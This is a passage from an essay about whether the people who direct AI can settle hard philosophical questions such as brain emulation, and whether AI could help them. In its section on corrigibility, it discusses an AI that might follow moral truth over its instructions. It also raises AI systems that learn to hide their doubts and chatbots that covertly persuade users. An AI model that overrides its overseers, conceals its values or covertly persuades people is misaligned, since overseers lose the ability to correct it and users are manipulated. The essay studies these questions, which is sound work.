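Dai and Shah were partly imagining different people directing AI. Dai pointed out that AI companies compete for customers, so their systems may end up obeying millions of ordinary users, who would all have to be careful. If the companies instead agreed to keep dangerous choices away from users, smaller competitors could offer those choices, and the companies would hold enormous power, which can corrupt people in its own ways. Shah hoped that overseers would hold most of the power and that governments would stop users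 from seriously harming everyone else. The health ministry is closer to Shah's picture, while a single patient with a home scanner would be closer to Dai's.

Shah had no good arguments for this optimism and removed it from the newsletter. The one consideration Shah offered in its favor was that, over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than new technology has led people's values astray. But Shah added that we would think so even if our ancestors' values had been corrupted, because we would be judging by the values we inherited. The historical record is therefore hard for either side to use as evidence.

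Shah and Dai never settled whether a corrigible AI could help solve metaphilosophy. Shah saw no reason why it couldn't, but Dai expected AI to speed up technology much more than philosophy.

### How right people need to be

Another objection in the same discussion is that people may only need to answer philosophical questions well enough to avoid a few terrible mistakes. That might be enough for a pretty good future, even if the best possible one requires the correct theory of well-being. A government that never learned whether brain emulation preserves people could still give everyone good health care and a long life.

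Dai accepted that there is a significant chance of this, but thought it unwise to rely on luck when so much is at stake. The commenter who raised the objection eventually agreed that humanity should put more effort into philosophy because it could otherwise lose a great deal of value, but did not agree that humanity is doomed without much more philosophical progress. This conclusion is much weaker and more plausible than the one Dai's argument first suggests.

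A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* similarly thinks that ordinary decent values will be good enough to prevent the worst outcomes. On this view, much of the danger comes from people who try to maximize the good according to some theory, while most people instinctively aim for "good enough". Moderation does protect against some errors. For example, an ambitious consequentialist might emulate an entire population to gain billions of years of life, while a government with modest aims would probably emulate only people who are dying.

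But ordinary decency gives less guidance about whose interests matter morally. Decent people in many societies kept slaves, and most decent people today eat animals without being sure it is permissible. If emulations are conscious and a government classifies them as software, decent officials could let companies copy, pause and delete them by the million.

How much a "pretty good" future would lose is also a value question. People who think a few billion happy lives are enough will see little reason to worry about the rest of the universe, while those who think every additional happy life matters equally will regard the same future as an almost total loss. People therefore have to take a position on some philosophical questions to decide how much philosophy they need.

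### Taking correction from people who are wrong

Dai has since argued that making AI obedient may conflict with making it good at philosophy. Nobody has established what values are, so a competent philosopher, human or artificial, should be unsure what they are. If moral realism is true, for example, an AI should arguably follow the moral truth where it conflicts with its instructions. An AI that takes this possibility seriously cannot be certain that it ought to obey.

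Corrigibility raises the same problem. If people are poor at philosophy and an AI system is better at it, the system would often have to accept correction from people who are wrong about very important matters. If the ministry's system found a sound argument that emulation kills, and ministers told it to go ahead with emulation anyway, a corrigible system would comply. Dai finds it hard to see how this could be justified from the system's point of view.

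Dai worries about how training would resolve the conflict. Developers who reward obedience might produce a system that adopts moral anti-realism only because that view gives it fewer reasons to disobey. The system might also become evasive about its own values or learn to hide its doubts. In each case its philosophical advice would be worse, and ministers would have trouble noticing.

One reply is that the work could be divided among several systems. One AI could do philosophical research but have no role in acting on its conclusions. Another could use that research to plan on behalf of human institutions, and simple tools not designed to be good at philosophy could carry out instructions. The person who suggested this was unsure whether the conflict would reappear.

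Separating the roles seems a sensible way to keep obedience from distorting research, but it makes the ministers' competence matter more. The research system would report that emulation kills, ministers would misread or dismiss the report, and the scanner would run anyway. Every AI in this arrangement would obey, so none would prevent the mistake.

A very competent system also has a reason to accept correction, because ministers can't yet tell whether it is competent or merely confident. A system with a subtle philosophical mistake would be just as confident in its argument. This supports obedience only while people lack a good way to check. It also assumes that ministers' wrong decisions would usually do less damage than those of an AI that nobody can stop.

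### From philosophers to officials

Even if philosophers are unreliable, the people who direct AI could be better or worse at settling value questions. The most obvious reason to expect them to do worse is that they have less philosophical training. In the experiments, the order of the questions changed philosophers' verdicts on cases about as much as other people's, so a lack of training may not make a minister much worse at judging cases. But training probably does help people notice when a conclusion doesn't follow, and ministers will need that skill when they receive long arguments from an AI system.

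Principals also have stronger conflicts of interest than philosophers. A philosopher who is wrong about emulation has little to lose, but a ministry might save a great deal of money if an emulation costs less than a hospital bed, and the company that makes the scanner would profit if emulation were judged to be survival. A company that sells the labor of AI systems has a financial reason to conclude that they can't suffer. These biases are easier to guard against than honest confusion because they push in predictable directions. A government can also exclude people with a financial stake from the decision, whereas confusion about metaphysics is too common to screen out.

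A third disadvantage is that the people who direct AI may have to decide quickly. Dai points out that in a fast-moving world, a corrigible system might need to consult its principals about many things. An extra minute per question wouldn't help much, judging by the philosophers whom Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked to reflect. A bigger problem for ministers would be having no time to publish a proposal, hear objections and change it.

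A person who directs AI alone also can't use disagreement to tell when a question is hard. Philosophers disagree about mind uploading, which shows that the question is difficult. A chief executive who decides it alone may never hear a dissenting view, and can take the lack of objections as a sign that the answer is certain.

On the other side, officials and voters choose policies rather than theories, and people can support the same policy for different reasons. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock advised on research using human embryos. Its members disagreed about when an embryo acquires moral importance, but most supported allowing research up to fourteen days after fertilization. Parliament made that limit law in 1990. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls arrangements like this incompletely theorized agreements.

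The ministry could try something similar. A consequentialist might support offering emulation to dying patients because they have little to lose, a deontologist because they have consented, and a virtue ethicist because the ministry has been honest with them about the doubts. None of them would have to give up their moral theory. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, philosophers agreed somewhat more about particular acts than about moral theories, although they disagreed about many practical matters too.

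Such agreements tend to fail when circumstances change. If a healthy forty-year-old asks for emulation, the consequentialist's reason no longer applies but the deontologist's still does, since the patient consents. If a dying patient is unconscious, the consequentialist's reason applies but the deontologist's doesn't, since the patient can't consent. An AI system that acts for the ministry will have to handle both cases, and the agreed policy doesn't specify which reason mattered. The embryo rule has worked for decades partly because it sets a simple numerical limit that nobody has to interpret.

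Agreement among the people with power can also leave out everyone else. Emulations would have no vote on whether they count as persons, and neither would animals or future generations. In a Forethought interview, Dai discusses whether a good future requires philosophers to reach agreement or only well-designed institutions. Institutions can do a lot to prevent haste and corruption, but they help less when the voters who design them share a blind spot about who deserves protection.

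### Deciding without an answer

The patient with two weeks to live could choose sensibly by weighing years of life against the odds. The general method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose ministers use the survey to estimate the probability that people survive emulation. If they leave out respondents who gave neither answer and rescale the rest, they get a probability of 0.337 for survival and 0.663 for death.

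A patient who would gain 40 years by surviving and lose 2 by dying in the scanner has an expected gain of

0.3366 × 40 − 0.6634 × 2 ≈ +12.1 years

A patient at an early stage of an illness might also stand to gain 40 years but have 30 to lose:

0.3366 × 40 − 0.6634 × 30 ≈ −6.4 years

The method recommends the procedure to the first patient and advises the second against it.

However, the share of philosophers who give an answer is not the probability that it is correct, since shared training could have misled the majority. The rescaling also drops nearly a fifth of the respondents. Some respondents may have answered "death" only because they doubted that the emulation would be conscious, and would otherwise have answered "survival". If that were true of one in five of those who answered "death", the probability of survival would rise to 0.47, and the second patient's expected loss of 6.4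 years would become a gain of nearly 3.

It is therefore more useful to work out how high the probability has to be. The first patient should accept if the chance of survival is above 4.8%, and the second only if it is above 42.9%. Ministers can consider 4.8% a low threshold without trusting the survey. They would need much better evidence to tell whether the chance is above 42.9%, and the philosophers' disagreement leaves them unable to settle the second case.

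Emulation would also differ from most risky treatments because it would preserve either everybody or nobody. If a drug works for a third of patients, a hospital that treats a thousand can expect to save more than three hundred. If a ministry emulates a thousand patients like the first one, it has about one chance in three of adding 40,000 years of life and two in three of losing 2,000. The average per patient is the same, but a cautious government might reasonably care that it can't spread the risk.

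So far, the calculation has measured everything in years of life. It becomes harder if ministers are also unsure which moral theory is right, because theories measure different things. Suppose they give equal probability to two theories. On the first, only years of life matter, so offering the procedure to the first patient is worth 12.1 years. On the second, it is wrong to take such a risk of killing someone. To average the two, ministers have to decide how many lost years of life that wrong is equivalent to. If it is equivalent to 10, offering the procedure is better than not offering it by about 1 year. If it is equivalent to 15, offering it is worse by about 1.5 years. Neither theory provides a way to convert the wrong into years, and philosophers disagree about whether a correct conversion exists.

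The calculation can also give extreme theories too much influence. If one theory holds that no number of years could outweigh a wrongful killing, then the calculation would rule out the procedure even if that theory had only a 1% chance of being true. Most people would not want all their decisions to depend on the theory they find least plausible.

Some philosophers would avoid the comparison by acting on whichever theory is most likely to be true, but that ignores how much is at stake. Applying the same rule to survival would mean refusing the first patient because death is more likely than not, even though the patient risks 2 years for a chance at 40. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have proposed imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. They might agree to offer emulation only to dying patients who ask for it. But the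 outcome depends on the bargaining rules, and there is no agreed set.

Philosophers also disagree about which method to use for making decisions when philosophers disagree. The methods often recommend the same option, so ministers can often act without choosing between them. Where the methods conflict, ministers can at least prefer options that they could later undo.

### Waiting

Delay is often the best of these options, and some people lose very little by it. The patient who has 30 years to lose can wait 28 of them and then, if the possible gain is still 40 years, face the same choice as the first patient. Philosophers or scientists may have learned more in the meantime, so waiting is better for this patient than either accepting now or refusing for good.

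The ministry might be able to postpone its decision even though a dying patient can't wait. If doctors could preserve a brain after natural death well enough to scan it later, the service could keep that option open without killing anyone. Defenders of the psychological view could regard the patient as waiting for treatment. Defenders of the biological view would think the patient had already died, so a later scan would not kill them. The ministry would have to pay for storage and trust its successors to decide wisely.

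Small trials of emulation are harder to reverse than they look. Suppose the government emulates a thousand people and gives them the right to vote. They will sincerely report that they survived, and most of them and their families will probably support the procedure. If a later government became convinced that emulation kills, it could legally stop the program, but it would face a growing group of voters who see themselves as proof that emulation is safe.

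In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai favors a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades, saying that some risks from AI probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without one. One reason is that treating AI systems well may require understanding consciousness, a notoriously hard problem.

A pause would prevent irreversible choices while it lasted, but the survey data suggest it might produce few answers. Even if opinion shifted steadily by 4 points every eleven years, which is faster than it moved on most of the survey's questions, an even split would become only about 61 to 39 after thirty years. A pause is more promising if people use it to improve their methods or institutions than if they wait for the present debates to finish.

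### Telling good arguments from effective ones

Ministers will probably discuss emulation with AI systems before deciding what to do about it. That would be harmless if people were persuaded mainly by good arguments. The best evidence on how easily AI can persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

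In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without knowing which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed people's opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

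| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three debaters spent eight hours practicing against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. This coaching narrowed the gap between them and the AI, but the improvement in their own performance could have been due to chance. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the human's group.

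In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when claims were false. The correlation between a persuader's claims being false and people feeling that their partner had made things up was 0.05.

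This is troubling for principals, since telling good arguments from persuasive ones is the part of philosophical competence they would need most. But the participants were ordinary people talking about ordinary policies for a few minutes, and ministers would have staff to check facts. The effects had also mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A ministry could therefore leave several months between an AI's briefing and the vote, though the effect of a good argument might fade as well.

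A second experiment is much more reassuring about everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

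Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The researchers point out that a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an attempt to persuade them, so experiments that assign people to such conversations probably exaggerate the danger to democracies. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI's success in experiments has not carried over to the real world.

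Unlike most voters, ministers would ask for the conversation. A minister who spends an afternoon questioning an AI about emulation is in something close to the condition that moved opinion by 21 points. The effect could be larger if the minister has no firm view to begin with.

People may also be less critical of AI than of one another. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI argued with people about matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. People who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded than those who believed they were talking to a human, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind. This is another reason for ministers to have a capable opponent in the room.

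Facts offer some protection in other fields. In *Just the Facts* (2026), AI conversations reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories about as much when the AI only supplied facts and counterarguments as when it tried to persuade. The conversations had much less effect when the AI had to persuade without evidence. So people do respond to content, but false content can persuade them too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. It could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling the AI to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracies.

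That instruction would help the ministry much less, because an AI could argue for either answer on emulation without saying anything false. It could stress in one briefing that people already survive the gradual replacement of most of their atoms, and in another that the same scan could produce two emulations. Since people seem to respond to the number of claims they hear, ministers should at least ask for both cases at the same length and read them slowly enough to think of objections.

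## Whether AI assistance would make up for the weakness

Developers can train an AI system to prove theorems by rewarding it whenever a computer confirms a proof. They have no such signal for whether a patient survives emulation, because an emulation would report having survived either way. So they have to reward answers that people judge to be good, and the system learns to give whatever answers those people favor.

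Suppose a company trains the health ministry's system by showing philosophers pairs of essays on emulation and adjusting the system toward the essays they prefer. The system learns to produce sound arguments if the philosophers prefer them, but if they prefer essays that reach their own conclusions, as myside bias would lead them to, it learns to predict what its readers believe. The system would get high marks in both cases, so the ministry would have trouble telling which had happened.

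Still, people know many things that nobody can check. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gives the example that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago, made some soup and vanished. People did not evolve to do philosophy, yet they gained some philosophical knowledge as a by-product of general intelligence, so AI might gain more if developers aim for it directly. Adelstein thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and that AI would probably get closer than humans even if it fell short. The comparison with humans is a fair reply to anyone who thinks uncheckable questions are hopeless. The argument is less encouraging about emulation, because people already agree about its example.

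### Copying philosophers

Language models learn from human writing, so they can pick up philosophers' opinions without special training. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, measured how closely a model could reproduce them. They started with a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the statements concerned scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it is. They told GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, to impersonate each respondent and rate the same statements. The average ratings of the real and simulated groups differed by 8.4 points per statement for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers.

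The result for philosophers is less surprising than the one for physicists, because the instructions included each philosopher's stated position in the debate but only career details, such as field and years of experience, for physicists. Today's models could presumably do better, but even a perfect imitation of a group would be right only as often as the group is. On the four survey questions that bear on the ministry's decision, the average philosopher got at most 1.9 right, so perfect copies would average no more than that.

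The simulated groups also disagreed much less than the human ones. For a typical statement, the standard deviation of human ratings was about 15 points larger among physicists and 12 points larger among philosophers. In an extreme case, half of a human group might rate a statement at 10 and the other half at 90, while every simulated member rates it at 50. The averages would match, though nobody in the human group is undecided. A ministry that polled simulated philosophers about emulation could conclude that the profession was mildly unsure when it was sharply divided.

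The copies improved on the originals in one respect, which was consistency. They were less likely to agree with both realist statements and statements that conflict with them. Consistency is worth having, but it doesn't settle who is right, since a realist and an anti-realist can both be consistent.

AI systems may be unable to learn some philosophical knowledge from text. Bentham's Bulldog considers the worry that a system that feels no pain might be unable to see why pain is bad. One reply is that models pick up human intuitions from their training data, and current models do reproduce the judgment that pointless agony is bad. Bentham's Bulldog suggests building conscious AI systems to do the moral thinking if this isn't enough. The ministry would then also have to decide what it owes those systems.

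### The ladder

To become better at philosophy than people are, a system needs training that rewards it for surpassing them. Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder":

1. Philosophers design tests and grade AI systems on how well they reason, whatever conclusions they reach.
2. Developers adjust the systems to earn higher grades, until the best are somewhat better at philosophy than most philosophers.
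3. Those systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.

The plan depends on graders being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce, as many readers of Parfit apparently can. How far successive generations of AI can improve depends on whether this margin between judging and producing lasts. Suppose philosophers score 100 on an invented scale of skill and can reliably judge work up to 10 points better than their own. If every generation has the same margin, the tenth generation of AI reaches 200. If the margin halves each time, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and no generation gets past 120.

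Bentham's Bulldog admits that the margin could run out but would find it a bit surprising, because the same pattern holds in other fields. Chess is one exception. Confirming that a move is the best available can take as much work as finding it, since both require considering the opponent's replies. Judging a philosophical argument is similar, because the argument is only as good as its answers to possible objections.

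Mistakes could also accumulate. If each round of grading has a 95% chance of rewarding real improvement rather than more persuasive writing, ten rounds will all do so only about 60% of the time. A system that passed by being persuasive would then grade its successors and might reward the same fault. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought, doubts that such repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to.

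The ladder could still work despite philosophers' disagreement about conclusions. A consequentialist and a deontologist can agree that an essay has misunderstood the footbridge case, and a system could learn from their shared grade. But philosophers seem no better than other people at judging moral premises, so they may have little to teach a system about them. The ladder could then produce systems that are superb at defending Kantianism or utilitarianism but disagree as much as human Kantians and utilitarians do.

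Bentham's Bulldog raises this possibility too, and replies that enough competence in biology lets a person see that the theory of evolution is true, so enough competence in philosophy might let a person see which moral theories are true. If that were right, we might expect the most able human philosophers to have begun to converge, but as far as Chalmers can tell, they disagree about as much as everyone else. Perhaps the required level of competence is far above any human's. The reply could then still be right, but nobody below that level could tell whether becoming more competent was bringing them closer to the truth.

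Graders also have to decide how to treat strange conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog would let them mark a system down for an answer that is wrong enough, such as saying that the Earth is flat. This is risky in ethics, because respectable moralists in a slaveholding society might have marked down an argument for abolition for the same reason. The Forethought interview discusses how rejecting moral reasoning that looks weird to humans could lock in something mediocre.

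Philosophers' standards may also shift, which would make them less reliable graders of AI's philosophical work. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues, who had 16 philosophy scholars assess anonymized answers to philosophical questions and interviewed them about AI. As the scholars became more familiar with AI, they increasingly acknowledged its formal competence but also drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned to notice what was missing, or they may have changed their standards so that AI would not meet them. With so few participants, the study is at most a reason for caution.

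The AI Philosophy Competition is for essays written mainly by AI, with a deadline of October 31, 2026. David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and other philosophers will judge the essays, and the results are due at the end of January. The results should give some idea of how highly professional philosophers rate the best AI philosophy, although entrants could guide the AI and choose which essays to submit.

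### How well models judge arguments

From the third step on, the ladder needs AI graders. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, tested models on questions where people have to rely on argument because no experiment or proof will settle the matter. Their index combines three tests:

| Test | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk | 60% |
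| ACCoRD | Give probabilities and preferences that should be consistent with one another | 20% |
| DTBench | Answer 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions, many involving copies or predictions of oneself | 20% |

In LMCA, a model scores well if its ratings match those of experts. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the reasoning is that people can judge the quality of an argument even when they disagree about its conclusion. In ACCoRD, one copy of a model, when questioned, might put the probability that people survive emulation at 30%, while another copy puts the probability that they survive and stay conscious at 35%. The model loses points because the second probability can't be higher than the first.

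Guessing at random would score 0. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a model with perfect judgment would score only about 85 on LMCA, because expert ratings are noisy. That puts the ceiling for the whole index at about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100). In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024 with no sign of leveling off, and companies have released stronger models since then.

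These are the best results available on AI's philosophical skills, and they are fairly encouraging. Experts who rated the same arguments agreed with one another much more than with the models, so people can apparently agree about the quality of arguments even when they disagree about answers. However, there were few raters, and one of them, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a high score on LMCA partly means agreeing with Cooper. Models did best on DTBench, which doesn't score contested views. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly, but a further 130 questions about which decision theory models favor don't count toward the score, so a model can score almost perfectly and still be wrong about whether to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

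Developers can also train models to be better judges. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports doing so with simple fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Most of the improvement was in picking out poor critiques, many of them written by models. This gain persisted when the critiques were reworded, so the judge had not just learned to recognize a bad writing style. Spotting bad arguments is useful in the early stages of improving AI assistance, but later stages need judges who can tell a very good argument from an even better one, and the training helped less with that.

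AI models did much worse on a harder test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, a judgment that resembles philosophy mainly in being difficult to check. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, give or take about 10 points, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Random guessing would score this well about 4% of the time, so if twenty models all guessed, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one of them would do so. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

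A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers and the model both had too little chance to think. By the commenter's estimate, researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote little before answering and could not search the web. Either might do better with more time.

The experiment's human results are more interesting for the ministry. Four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in two separate pairs and revised their scores. Agreement between the two pairs was 53% before the discussions, and 68% afterward when Baig and colleagues counted only the judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about. Some of the original disagreement came from misreading. The two pairs never talked to each other, so persuasion between colleagues can't easily explain the improvement. The ministry could copy this design by having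 its philosophical advisers discuss emulation in separate groups and then comparing the results.

### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for work on the future of AI, has a plan that relies less on graders. Bentham's Bulldog calls it arguably the most promising one:

1. Train several highly intelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, another to general principles or to simple theories.
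2. Test them on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. Ask the most successful systems the questions nobody can check, and trust their answers.

The main advantage of this approach over the ladder is that nobody has to recognize brilliant philosophy. But it works only if the methods that do best on checkable questions also do best on questions that can't be checked.

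They might not, because the tests can only rank systems on habits that affect the test results. The next table gives invented scores for four systems that differ in two ways.

| System | Prefers simple theories | Trusts intuitions about cases | Score on checkable questions | Would it push the man off the footbridge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 90 | No |
| B | Yes | No | 90 | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | 70 | No |
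| D | No | No | 70 | Yes |

Preferring simple theories helps in physics, so the tests eliminate C and D, the two poor reasoners. Moral intuitions don't affect how well a reasoner predicts eclipses, so A and B tie for first place and still disagree about the footbridge.

It could also carry over a harmful habit. If a strong preference for simplicity helps in physics, the winning system might favor the theory that only pleasure matters. About half of philosophers think several different things make a life go well. If they are right, a method that worked well in physics would mislead the ministry.

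History gives some reason to doubt that skill at questions with checkable answers carries over to philosophy. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and any test of mathematics would have ranked both near the top. Yet they disagreed about whether space exists apart from the things in it, which nobody could then check, and Leibniz spent his last years arguing about it with Newton's ally Samuel Clarke.

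Bentham's Bulldog grants that reaching the right moral view may depend on starting with the right intuitions. But highly intelligent systems would presumably lack some common human biases, such as underestimating large numbers of victims because we can't picture them. How much this helps depends on why philosophers disagree. If the main cause is bias, better reasoners should agree more. But if philosophers disagree mainly because they can reject an opponent's premise without giving up much else they believe, better reasoners will also be better at working out a position without that premise.

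Recent tests offer a little evidence on whether ability carries over. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen as models have become more capable in general, which favors Shulman's view. But at three companies, the model that did best on many other tests did not do best on the index, and two leading models scored near chance on *TASTE*. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for Epoch's employees, including the two that top its general index of capabilities. So general ability seems to help models argue well, but it seems to be a poor guide to their judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing.

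### When the systems agree

Bentham's Bulldog would combine several methods and trust the answers on which they converge, since very different approaches are unlikely to reach the same false conclusion by accident. As with philosophers' votes, this reasoning holds only if the AI systems make their mistakes independently.

Suppose five AI systems answer a yes-or-no question about emulation and each has a 70% chance of being right. If they are independent and all five agree, the chance that they are right is about 99%. If they all took the answer from the same books, the chance is still 70%.

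Even a little shared influence can make the systems' unanimous answers much less reliable. If the training data determine the answer to one question in ten, and the systems answer the rest independently, they will agree on every question of the first kind but on only 17% of the others. About two-fifths of their unanimous answers will then come from the data, and a unanimous answer will be right about 87% of the time. If the data determine half the answers, that figure falls to 74%.

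Systems trained on most of the same human writing could agree because that writing favors one answer. Changing their reasoning styles, as Shulman proposes, would reduce this problem but not remove it. Developers could go further by training some systems without any philosophy written after a certain date, or without the literature on personal identity, and checking whether those systems still reached the same answer.

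Agreement on an unpopular conclusion would be more impressive. If systems that had read thousands of papers favoring the psychological and biological views all settled on a third view that few people had defended, imitation would be a poor explanation, though a shared flaw in their training might still be the cause. Ministers would also find an unfamiliar answer hard to accept, so they might be most inclined to dismiss the answers that most deserve attention.

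The AI systems might also continue to disagree, in which case Bentham's Bulldog would trust them only where they agree. That could leave the ministry's one question unanswered, since people who agree about much else disagree about emulation.

### Whether philosophy will fall behind technology

Even if some plan for AI philosophy would work, AI could advance technology first. Wei Dai expects something like this. People understand how mathematics and science work much better than how philosophy works, and the methods look different, so Dai is suspicious of the assumption that the same AI techniques will succeed equally well at all three. A reply to the April 2026 post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* develops the contrast. Mathematicians have logic and set theory as a formal account of what they do. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealized rule that considers every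 computer program that could have produced the evidence and gives more weight to shorter ones. Both accounts are imperfect, but philosophy has no comparable account.

The post sets out the opposing case, which rests on Williamson's view that philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, there is no fundamental gap in method, and AI that can automate the other sciences should also be able to automate philosophy. Williamson also thinks philosophy advances more through small contributions from thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, than through rare geniuses, so thousands of copies of an AI system could divide up the work. He usually defends the comparison with science by arguing that each supposed difference misdescribes philosophy or science, or doesn't matter.

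The post's author still thinks Dai is more likely to be right, though without much confidence. That view seems more plausible, and it doesn't depend on whether philosophy is a science. Sciences differ greatly in how quickly researchers discover their mistakes, and AI has improved fastest where feedback is quick. Even if Williamson is right about everything, philosophy could still be among the last sciences to benefit from AI. One commenter said that it is unusually easy to get stuck in wrong answers in philosophy, because contradictions are harder to see than in mathematics and real-world results don't expose mistakes.

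Bentham's Bulldog expects philosophy to move faster than fields in which AI has to wait for physical experiments, because philosophy needs no laboratories. A thousand AI systems could write a century's worth of papers on personal identity in a week. But most of the last century's papers made the rival theories more sophisticated without settling which was true. Doing the same work faster would improve the theories but still leave people to choose between them.

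Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, thinks the obstacle is mainly the lack of a working definition of philosophy. Ruthenis proposes defining philosophical reasoning as finding the concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately, as chemists did when they arrived at atoms and molecules. When researchers keep favoring different sets of concepts, as psychologists do, Ruthenis takes this as a sign that nobody has found the right set yet. Philosophers' disagreement about personal identity would then be evidence against all of the existing theories. The definition fits questions that eventually become sciences, but it is harder to apply to emulation, where people can already study the body, the memories and the character separately and still not know which of them the patient's survival depends on.

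Carlsmith is less inclined to treat philosophy as a special case. Carlsmith thinks the main difficulty will be getting AI systems to use abilities they already have, a problem developers also face in other research that relies on argument. Simple fine-tuning has improved a judge of arguments, which fits this view. Carlsmith allows that philosophy, and ethics most of all, may need extra care because it is especially hard to evaluate or because the right way of doing it may be specific to humans.

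The Conceptual Reasoning Index shows AI getting steadily better at philosophical argument, but nobody has measured that progress on the same scale as progress in engineering. Dai worries about the gap between the two, which can grow while both improve, so the index doesn't settle whether philosophy will keep up with engineering.

### Advice without answers

AI might help ministers a good deal even if it never finds the correct answers to philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog places current models below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates. In the weakest outcome that Bentham's Bulldog expects, future models become extremely sharp philosophers, better than any human at formulating objections and stating claims precisely, but remain as far from consensus as human philosophers are. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most of the future's potential value would probably still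 be lost in that case, because securing it requires correct answers to very hard questions.

A prototype of roughly this kind of system already exists. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes Pensatura, which Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing to supply "philosophy on demand" to people with decisions to make. It coordinates AI tasks for finding sources, building arguments and searching for objections, and saves the results for later inquiries. For each argument, it records the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, so an objector can challenge either. It can also check formalized arguments in Lean. So far it covers only philosophical questions about AI research.

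For emulation, a record like this might contain the argument that a person survives emulation, starting from the psychological view of personal identity. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises. If someone then objected that one scan could produce two emulations, the record would show the premise amended to allow only one successor. A minister could see that the dispute depends on this amended premise. Neither Lean nor the record would show whether it is true, but the minister would at least know when a briefing had assumed the premise without defending it.

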